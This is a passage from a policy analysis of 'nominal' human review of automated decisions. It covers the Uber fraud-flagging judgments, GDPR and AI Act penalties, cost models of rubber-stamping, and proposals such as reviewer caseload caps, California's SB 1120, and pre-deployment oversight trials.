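The AP found that no person had taken part in Uber's decisions, so it didn't have to assess the quality of anyone's review. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to do so in cases that drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. It gave three linked judgments on 4 April 2023.

In one case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under its protocols, they were supposed to consider facts beyond the software's output.

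The court rejected this explanation for three of the four drivers. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court noted that Uber's messages to drivers were very general and mentioned no concrete conduct. It also considered that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and concluded that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted before making a final decision. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the driver's account, and the court accepted that as plausible evidence of real human involvement.

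Fountain Court (2023), an article by a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that Uber had won this point in the lower court. The protocols may well have been the same throughout, but the appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers had done with them, and Uber couldn't show it.

An interview is good evidence because the driver was there and can contradict the firm, whereas a log entry has no such witness. But a conscientious reviewer might study a driver's trips for an hour without calling, while a careless one might call and read out a two-minute script. Firms that learn from this case may add a call without reviewing any more carefully.

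The judgments also covered what Uber and Ola had to tell drivers about matters such as ride allocation, pricing and fraud scores. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the court wanted drivers to learn which factors a system considered and roughly how heavily it weighed them. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason for withholding everything, but it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš prefers a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. The narrow reading rewards nominal human review, because a firm that persuades a court that a person made the decision can also withhold the explanation.

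### Do large fines for omission lead to nominal review?

Under the GDPR, nominal human review breaches Article 22 just as omitting review does. The maximum fine is the same for both, but a regulator's chance of proving the violation differs.

Suppose the invented firm is part of a company as large as Uber and expects a fine of €825 million for either form of bypass. Paying someone to click through its 100,000 applications costs €10,000 a year, which is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of a fine by at least one in 82,500. Almost any firm would expect a reviewer's name on each file to lower the chance by that much, so a fine of this size should nearly eliminate omission among firms that know about it.

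Large fines could eliminate nominal review too. Real review costs €590,000 more than nominal review, so the firm would pay for it once the chance of a fine for nominal review exceeded about one in 1,400 a year. Large fines therefore push firms towards nominal review only if firms believe that regulators will almost never prove it, or that courts will punish it much more lightly.

Both beliefs are plausible at present. PPC Land reports that the AP's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. But the AP imposed its largest fine in a case where it found no reviewers at all. The Amsterdam court rejected Uber's claim of human review, but only because drivers had sued, and it ordered Uber to hand over information instead of fining it. A regulator could change how firms weigh the risk by imposing one substantial fine for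 nominal review. It could also justify a larger fine for nominal review than for openly omitting review, since a firm that uses a signature to hide automation makes it harder for people to object.

Legal advice published after Uber's fine may not help much. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that a human should remain available to step in when people feel a result is unfair. That is roughly one of the British safeguards. In the EU, having a human available doesn't make an automated decision lawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The article explains the exceptions earlier, but a busy manager may remember only the conclusion.

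Uber says its policies now include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether its reviewers weigh the evidence or just click through. The most direct way for the AP to test whether the investigation led to real review would be to plant fake fraud alerts with obvious mistakes in the reviewers' queue.

### Penalty designs

European law sets two different caps on fines. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, a breach of Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, breaches of most duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight, can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms.

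The table compares how these caps and two other designs would apply to a platform as large as Uber and to a small agency that screens job applications.

| Design | Platform with turnover of €44.5 billion | Agency with turnover of €2 million |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 83 (maximum) | €1.78 billion | €20 million |
| AI Act Article 99, oversight duties (maximum) | about €1.34 billion | €60,000 |
| €295 per decision, for 100,000 decisions | €29.5 million | €29.5 million |
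| €4,000 a day, for one year | €1.46 million | €1.46 million |

The AI Act caps the agency's fine at €60,000. If the agency handles 100,000 applications and saves €590,000 a year by rubber-stamping them, that fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The GDPR allows a much larger fine than the agency could pay, but regulators can often fine the employer instead, because the employer usually remains responsible under the GDPR for decisions that an agency makes on its behalf.

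Fines per decision do well in the cost model because they rise with what a firm saves. They work less well when a firm makes only a few decisions, each with serious consequences. If Uber had skipped an hour's review for each of 126 drivers, with a 2% chance of detection, a fine of €1,800 per driver would cancel the saving. The total, about €227,000, would be small for a company of Uber's size and may be far below what the drivers lost. A legislator could set the fine per decision at the greater of the review cost and the harm, divided by the probability of detection. New York's daily fine for each violation looks like a rough version of this.

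A daily penalty makes a company pay more the longer it delays. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not given two drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered. The company had supplied more detail about its human review but not about the automated part of the decision. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' side, €4,000 was accruing for each day Uber failed to comply, with no upper limit. The judge refused to cap the penalty, reasoning that it could give Uber enough incentive to comply. At its 2025 turnover, Uber takes in €4,000 about every three seconds, so the incentive seems weak unless the court raises the amount.

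Daily penalties also work only if a court can check whether the firm has followed the order. A judge can see whether Uber has sent a driver a list of factors, but an order to review every case meaningfully would lead to daily disputes over whether the reviewers had complied. An order limiting each reviewer to a fixed number of cases would be easier to enforce.

None of these designs applies to the manager who sets the reviewers' quotas. Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act normally fall on the organisation. But when the AP fined the face recognition company Clearview AI in 2024, it said it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

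Managers would have to remain personally liable after changing jobs, since most of the people involved could have left within six years. British financial regulation makes it easier to prove who was responsible by requiring banks to name in advance the senior manager in charge of each area. A similar rule for human review would require a firm to name the person who decides how many cases each reviewer handles.

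### Private claims

The August fine does not compensate drivers, who have to go to court for damages. PersonalData.io told Reuters that it is preparing a class action. The law firm CMS (2026) judges that fines have so far mattered more than damages in the Netherlands, perhaps because courts have awarded small sums. It expects that large collective claims could change this.

One such claim against Uber is already under way. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, a Dutch foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides. It wants to represent people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. Oxera, an economic consultancy hired by the foundation, estimated that hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset, with an average loss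 of €7,508 a year. These are a claimant's preliminary figures, and they cover pay, not account closures. If a court accepted them, compensation for about 110,000 driver-years of such losses would equal the AP's fine.

The foundation also asks the court to make Uber hand over profits from the alleged breach. In principle, this remedy suits cases of bypassed human review better than damages do, because it takes away what the firm saved on reviewers, which may be much more or less than the harm to the people affected. Like damages, it deters firms only if someone discovers the breach.

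Rejected job applicants have much less to claim. If 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, the average applicant has a 1% chance of getting one. If the job would have been worth €5,000 to them, the expected loss from an unfair rejection is about €50. Together, the retailer's 3,600 rejected applicants might claim €180,000, which would barely cover the cost of a complicated lawsuit. Drivers and patients, who lose something they already had or clearly needed, are more likely to find a lawyer.

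The other obstacle is proof. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have required firms to disclose evidence in some cases where a high-risk system had harmed someone, which might have given claimants access to a deployer's records of human oversight. Metikoš pointed out that the directive would have helped only after the harm had occurred. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

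Under the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

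The directive covers software but compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient could claim for injury if an insulin pump's software proposed a dangerous dose and a badly designed screen kept the doctor from rejecting it, but a driver who lost income or an applicant who missed out on a job could not claim for those losses. Claims are also made against the product's maker, so the directive does little about an employer or insurer whose staff approve whatever the software proposes.

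### Contractual penalties for keeping reviewers

Firms could also promise each other to maintain real oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a provider of AI-assisted expert work that promises to pay its client a penalty if the work fails. The penalty is meant to show that the provider still employs people who can catch the AI's errors, which a client can't tell from the finished work.

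For this to work, the penalty must be large enough to compensate the client on average, even though the client can't always prove a failure. It must also be small enough for the provider to pay and for a court to enforce, since courts in many countries refuse to enforce excessive contractual penalties.

Suppose a failure would cost the client €100,000 and the client could prove it half the time. For the expected penalty to cover the loss, the penalty has to be at least €200,000, so the court must be willing to enforce twice the loss. If the client checks the work with software built on the same AI model that produced it, the software may make the same mistakes as the model. If that lowered the chance of proof to 37.5%, the penalty would have to be about 2.7 times the loss.

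Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have allowed penalties larger than the loss, provided they are not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party they protect. Bauer asks whether keeping capable human reviewers could be such an interest, and finds a circular problem. Courts will recognise the interest only if clients are paying for that capacity, but clients will pay for it only if large penalties let them tell which providers have it.

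The model therefore has two stable outcomes. Courts may enforce only compensation, which leaves providers unable to use a promised penalty to show that they have real reviewers, or they may enforce penalties large enough to distinguish those providers from the rest. For England, the tipping point between the two is about 1.77 times the loss. If insurers stop covering AI failures, providers can't credibly promise large sums, and courts may go back to enforcing only compensation. Bauer finds that restoring the insurance would not necessarily reverse this.

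Bauer calibrated these figures using legal sources and a grid of hypothetical cases, rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. A proof checker has verified the model's core logic, but that doesn't show that the numbers are realistic. Bauer founded and runs a compliance advisory firm, Aegis Compliance and Strategies, which might benefit if clients began to demand such guarantees.

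Contractual penalties for missed errors would work only between parties who both want real review. An employer that fears a large fine might well require its screening agency to pay a penalty for every planted error its reviewers miss. But one that chose the agency because its reviews were suspiciously cheap wouldn't ask for this, and applicants have no contract in which they could demand it.

### A joint action on recruitment

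The European data protection authorities have chosen recruitment as the subject of their 2027 joint action. Each year, national authorities examine how organisations in their own countries handle one subject, then pool their findings. Earlier rounds have covered subjects such as the right to have personal data erased. Participating authorities can approach employers without waiting for a complaint, which matters most in hiring.

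Much will depend on what the authorities ask for. Many earlier exercises relied heavily on questionnaires, which in recruitment would probably collect the same mistaken beliefs that the ICO heard from British employers. The authorities would learn more by asking each employer for one week of review times, software scores and final decisions. An employer that could not supply these would have to explain, as Uber had to in Amsterdam, how it knows that its reviewers have any effect on decisions.

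## Limits built into the decision process

An employer can give a regulator accurate review times and still assign one recruiter 3,600 applications to review in an afternoon. Legislators could regulate that workload. Structural limits, such as a cap on cases per reviewer, constrain how a firm makes decisions and make human review harder to bypass whether or not anyone audits the firm. Most of these limits also raise costs for firms that already review properly. Firms can get around all of them, but doing so usually takes more effort than clicking through a case.

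### Caps on cases per reviewer

A cap on the number of applications each reviewer may handle per day reduces the wage saving that makes nominal review attractive. The hypothetical firm in the cost model handles 100,000 applications a year and saves €590,000 by paying for ten-second approvals instead of ten-minute reviews. If the law limited each reviewer to 48 applications in an eight-hour day, or ten minutes each, the firm would need about 2,083 working days of reviewers' time and would pay €600,000 for it, whether or not the reviewers read the applications. The table shows the effect of looser caps, assuming a €5 million fine.

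| Cap per reviewer per day | Cost of nominal review | Saving over real review | Detection probability that makes real review cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €590,000 | 11.8% |
| 480 | €60,000 | €540,000 | 10.8% |
| 96 | €300,000 | €300,000 | 6% |
| 57 | about €505,000 | about €95,000 | 1.9% |
| 48 | €600,000 | €0 | none needed |

A cap of 480 reviews a day, ten times the honest pace, hardly affects whether the firm chooses real or nominal review. With a cap of 57 a day, real review is cheaper even if the regulator has only a 2% chance of proving that the firm's review is nominal.

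An auditor can also check a caseload cap more easily than whether reviewers are paying attention. Dividing the year's decisions by the number of days reviewers were paid for gives the average daily caseload, and the firm already keeps both figures for other reasons.

But a cap makes omission more tempting. Without one, a 2.2% chance of proving omission was enough to make the firm switch to clicking. With a cap of 48, clicking saves nothing, so the firm compares the €600,000 cost of reviewers with the expected fine for having none. Omission then costs the firm more than hiring reviewers only if the chance of proving it exceeds 12%. A paperwork audit that checks for a named reviewer did little good on its own but becomes useful alongside a cap.

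A firm can most easily get around a cap by spreading nominal reviews across many employees. If 50 shop managers each spent eight minutes a day approving 48 rejections, they would finish the year's applications in 42 working days for €10,000. The cap therefore has to apply to hours that the firm sets aside only for review. Even then, reviewers might do other work while a case is open. If the firm recovered half the value of the idle time that way, nominal review would again save it €295,000.

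A cap does less to restrain health insurers, because they save on claims as well as wages. In the earlier example, an insurer kept €1 million a year by not overturning 2,000 wrong denials. A cap of 48 would lower the required detection probability from 31.8% to 20%, which is still high.

A daily cap on reviews costs firms that review honestly money when some cases are easy. If a recruiter needed only one minute for 30% of the applications, proper review would cost €438,000, but a cap of 48 a day would raise the cost to €600,000. A minimum time for every case would be worse, since a daily cap lets a reviewer spend thirty seconds on one file and twenty minutes on another. Legislators could set different caps for easy and hard cases, but firms would then have a reason to label hard cases easy.

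Neither the AI Act nor the American rules on insurers described below cap caseloads or set a minimum review time. Other rules do limit caseloads. California has limited the number of patients per hospital nurse since 2004, and Gujarat limited how many plants an audit team could take on in a year.

### Judgement before advice

A cap gives reviewers time, but they may still wait and then approve the system's advice without evaluating the case. A firm can discourage this by hiding the advice until the reviewer has decided. In hiring, for example, a recruiter reads the application, enters "advance" or "reject" with a reason, and only then sees the software's score. The recruiter may change the decision, and the log keeps both versions. Green calls such designs cognitive forcing functions and considers them worth further testing.

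This blocks nominal review fairly well, because the reviewer has nothing to approve. But it fails if the queue contains only applicants whom the software rejected. A recruiter who enters "reject" every time would agree with the software in all 3,600 cases and appear to have judged each one independently. The firm therefore has to mix in, in random order, applicants whom the software recommended. If there were 400 of them, the same recruiter would reject them all, and anyone reading the log would notice. Reading those 400 applications would add about 11% to the cost of review.

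The firm also loses the time a ready-made recommendation would have saved, so the software becomes a second opinion. To recover that time, a firm can leak the advice, for example by sorting the queue by the software's score.

Green doubts that better design can fully fix human oversight. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, and judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Having reviewers decide before they see the prediction avoids that difficulty, but they may still be less accurate than the software. No law in the cases covered here requires reviewers to decide first, though Colorado's August draft would have rewarded employers that adopted this practice.

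### Software that waits for a reason

Firms can also build systems that cannot act until a person supplies substantive input. An insurer's software might issue a denial only after a doctor has opened the medical record and entered a clinical reason, and might offer no way to select 50 claims at once. These limits prevent a firm from skipping human involvement or approving decisions in batches. If entering the reason took two minutes, it would cost the hypothetical firm €120,000 a year.

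Recital 73 of the AI Act comes close to this idea. It states that, where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. Recitals guide interpretation of the Act but create no duties. Article 14 itself requires only an override and a way to stop the system, so the system can act until somebody uses them.

Firms used to evade a demand for reasons by pasting the same sentence into every file. A language model can now write a different and plausible reason for each one, so written reasons are weak evidence of human review. Firms would find it harder to fake information that the software doesn't hold, such as what a patient's doctor said on the phone. Courts seem to give weight to such conversations. Uber's interview with one driver persuaded the Amsterdam court that a person had been involved in that decision.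 *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court included discussing the outcome with the people concerned among the controls that kept decisions from being solely automated.

### Rules that a qualified person must decide

AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a copy of the state's law in an online archive of AI legislation, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. They must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

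Federal rules impose a similar condition on Medicare Advantage plans. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, a doctor or other suitable professional with a current licence must review a denial before the plan issues it. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More* reports that CMS, the federal Medicare agency, explained in a rule that plans must judge medical necessity from the specific patient's circumstances. A February 2024 CMS memo allows algorithms to assist, but the AAMC, an association of American medical colleges, quotes the memo's warning that an algorithm relying on "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history" would not comply.

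These rules block omission. They also block one kind of scope avoidance, because they apply no matter how much weight the software carries. A New York employer can escape Local Law 144 by calling its tool advisory, but a Californian insurer that does so still needs a doctor to make each denial. The insurer may not need a doctor, however, if it refuses a claim for a reason other than medical necessity, such as a missing form or a service the plan excludes.

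The rules take little of doctors' time where most requests succeed, because they still let staff use software to help approve requests without a doctor. If an insurer received 100,000 requests and denied 10%, its doctors would review 10,000. The same design would save little review time in hiring, where employers reject nearly all applicants.

An insurer can still meet the requirement for a doctor through nominal review, as Cigna is alleged to have done. SB 1120 discourages this by requiring that a denial sent to the treating doctor name the professional responsible and give their direct telephone number. If an insurer's doctor signs 300 denials in a day and one in twenty leads to a ten-minute call, that doctor will spend two and a half hours on the phone defending decisions about patients whose files they never opened. An insurer could let the calls go to voicemail, but that would break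 the rule, and any treating doctor could check by calling the number.

The time limits, by contrast, encourage faster review. An insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. An understaffed insurer can meet both deadlines by spending less time on each case, and the law does not stop it from allowing only seconds.

To enforce compliance, the state examines health plans during its regular on-site surveys and can impose a penalty for each failure. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), requires the insurers the department supervises to open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance. An inspector who examined only the software would learn little about the doctors.

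SB 1120's strongest limit may be its rule on treatment already under way. An insurer can't end that treatment until the patient's own provider knows of the decision and has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient's needs. This gives a role to someone the insurer doesn't employ and whose productivity it can't set.

The federal rule for Medicare Advantage applies when a plan expects to issue a denial. It doesn't govern the earlier steps that determine which cases reach a doctor, such as when UnitedHealth's coordinators set review dates with help from nH Predict.

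### Two people for a biometric match

The benefit of the AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification depends on the two people checking each match separately. If each person rejects 80% of false matches and they work independently, the pair will reject 96%. If the second person sees the first one's confirmation and copies it three times out of four, the pair will reject only 84%. Two checks also lose more genuine matches than one. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of those, the pair working independently will reject 19%.

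The rule stops a deployer from leaving people out, but it can make nominal review more attractive. If the hypothetical firm had to use two reviewers per application, honest review would cost €1.2 million, while having both reviewers simply click through would cost €20,000. The saving from nominal review would double to €1.18 million, and the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 11.8% to 23.6%. The second reviewer might report what happened, but it is hard to know whether that makes up for the larger saving. A cap on cases would be a more reliable safeguard against nominal review.

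*Recital 73* interprets the requirement generously. The two people may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording both confirmations in the system's log can be enough. A log with two names and two times has the same weakness as one with a single name. AESIA recommends that organisations write the double check into their governance procedures, which would give an auditor another document.

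The exemption covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or refusal of entry. A member state that wants two officers to check each match can keep the requirement, because the exemption isn't automatic.

Outside those areas, a deployer can avoid the rule by having people step up to the camera. The European Commission gives the example of face recognition at a stadium entrance that looks for banned spectators. The Commission doesn't regard this identification as remote, because people actively step in front of the system to get in. A fan whom the software mistakes for a banned spectator at the gate would have no right under this rule to have a second person check the match, although a fan misidentified by cameras in the stands probably would.

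### A person on request

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, use the term "human on request" for the GDPR's right to human intervention after a lawful automated decision. Britain now relies on this right for most decisions. Shoosmiths observes that the 2025 Act removes much of the incentive to involve a person before the decision, so the person's main role becomes reviewing it afterwards.

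This approach gives firms less reason to review cases in name only and focuses reviewers' time where errors are more likely. Suppose a system issues 1,000 refusals, 40 of them wrong, and each review takes ten minutes. If 10% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the others ask for a person, a reviewer would examine 52 cases in under nine hours, instead of all 1,000 in 167 hours. But a reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors they see would fix only about three of the 40. If 80% of the wrongly refused asked, the reviewer would fix about 26 in just over 13 hours.

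The value of the right therefore depends mostly on how many wronged people use it, and firms can keep that number low by hiding the contact form or taking so long to answer that the job is gone. They can also let the second reviewer copy the software's decision too. A useful rule would set a deadline for the review, keep the outcome open until then, and give the reviewer power to reverse it. It could also require firms to publish how many people asked for a review and how many won.

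Regulators can enforce Article 22. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders, partly because the company had not provided the safeguards the article requires, which include human intervention. But Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 22's predecessor, a 1995 rule, as rarely enforced and easily circumvented. They argue that treating human intervention as an individual right does little to show whether the intervention is meaningful, and they would rather make firms use impact assessments to evaluate and demonstrate its quality.

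### Banning some uses

A ban applies whether or not a reviewer was paying attention, because human review cannot make the use lawful. The AI Act bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, systems that recognise employees' emotions at work. A ban also rules out any useful applications, so regulators have to be sure that the harm outweighs their benefits.

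Firms and agencies can still try scope avoidance, because a ban covers only uses that fit its definition. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses that the ban on real-time biometric identification applies only if the system identifies people remotely, works in real time, operates in a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement. Police who search recorded footage the next day are therefore outside the ban, though the Act regulates that use in other ways.

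The Act's ban on predicting who will commit a crime also has an exception for tools that support human judgment. It covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, but not systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts. An agency could be tempted to describe its tool as that kind of support to avoid the ban.

Green favours more bans, which he calls "red lines". He reports that 62 civil society organisations asked the EU for red lines on uses such as predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice. The Commission's 2021 proposal permitted most of the applications they listed and classed them as high-risk.

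### Green's alternative

Green proposes that, before deployment, government agencies justify any use that is not banned. He calls this two-stage process institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the use of an algorithm in the decision. The agency must consider how much individual discretion the decision requires, and whether rigorous and transparent tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the agency may largely automate it, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should continue to decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

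The agency must also show that its human oversight works. Green suggests starting with laboratory trials on members of the public, because they are quick and cheap and can reveal where people go wrong. The agency would then test the staff who will use the tool. After adoption, it would keep collecting data, such as whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

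In the second stage the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and justify their final decision in response, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

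Requiring agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that staff can oversee it would block nominal review at the point where it is easiest to see. If staff approved every planted error in a trial, the agency would have no evidence to present and could not use the tool. The requirement also places responsibility on the leaders who chose the system. Green thinks that leaders who adopt a tool without this evidence shouldn't be able to blame the staff later.

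An agency could still skew its records by testing its best staff or giving them light caseloads. Requiring an independent team to repeat the trial would help, for the same reasons that re-checks helped in Gujarat. Staff in a trial also know they are being watched, which is why the later monitoring matters. A council may also approve a bad tool because voters like it.

The proposal covers governments, and private employers have no council to persuade, but a regulator could still require them to run the trial. If ten recruiters each reviewed 100 applications with planted errors, at ten minutes per application, their time would cost the hypothetical firm €6,000, or 1% of its annual bill for real review. Getting employers to publish the results would be harder, since those in New York already avoid publishing audits that might help someone sue them.

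### The trap of adding a person

Several of these limits add people to a process. Crootof and colleagues warn against doing this to repair a bad system. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator notices that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and adds a person, knowing that people handle them well. The legislator expects the strengths of both, but the combination has its own problems, such as automation bias.

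In "Humans in the Loop", Crootof, Kaminski and Price take no position on whether to delegate decisions to machines, and say they disagree among themselves on the question. They recommend stating what the person is for and then regulating the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where law has done this with some success.

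By this standard, SB 1120's requirement for a doctor is incomplete, because it gives the doctor a clear task but doesn't address the caseload or the screen the doctor uses. A cap on cases and a ban on batch approval would solve part of the problem. The same criticism applies more strongly to the two-person rule, because two tired officers looking at the same misleading photograph will often make the same mistake.

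Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people check individual outputs, others watch for patterns over weeks and retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules.

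### Accountability for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that involving a person in each decision is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, think overall accountability matters more.

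This position makes sense for much of finance. A bank must accept or block a card payment within seconds, and people could not review millions of them. A senior manager who is responsible for the whole system can test it, set limits and stop it. The bank also loses money when its fraud filter fails, so it has its own reason to care about errors.

The argument for relying on a manager who is accountable to the firm is weaker where errors cost the firm little, as in hiring, because the manager then has little reason to look for errors unless a regulator can find them. Accountability also comes after the harm. It would be more useful combined with approval before deployment and a way for affected people to reach a person, neither of which requires a reviewer for every case.

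### Delay, cost and accuracy

Firms object that these measures make decisions slower and more expensive. For the hypothetical firm, ten minutes per application costs €600,000 a year, and employers may pass on some of this cost by advertising fewer jobs or accepting fewer applications. This objection is stronger against a requirement that a person decide every case than against caps. A cap set at the pace of proper review costs a firm that already reviews properly almost nothing extra, unless many of its cases are easy. A firm that complains of a large new cost is therefore partly revealing how little time it used to give reviewers.

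Delay matters most when an applicant or patient is waiting for the decision. A ten-minute minimum review would not help patients if it delayed their approval by a week. SB 1120 limits delays by setting deadlines and requiring a doctor only for denials. A regulator could combine those deadlines with a cap on cases per doctor, which would force an insurer to hire more doctors when its caseload grows.

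The objection about accuracy is harder to answer. Suppose a system gets ten decisions in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who corrects eight of them but overturns 15 correct ones leaves 17 wrong decisions. Longer review times won't necessarily help, because the reviewer is less accurate than the software. A cap would then force the firm to pay more for worse results.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between catching a system's errors and the harder aim of making the person and the system together perform better than either does alone. If a firm's trials show that its reviewers do neither, it should probably stop asking them to approve each case, and the law should allow this. The reviewers could instead check for patterns, such as whether the software has begun to reject one group more often, and hear from people who object to decisions. These people often bring facts that the software never had,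 so even a reviewer who is less accurate than the software may be able to improve on its decision.
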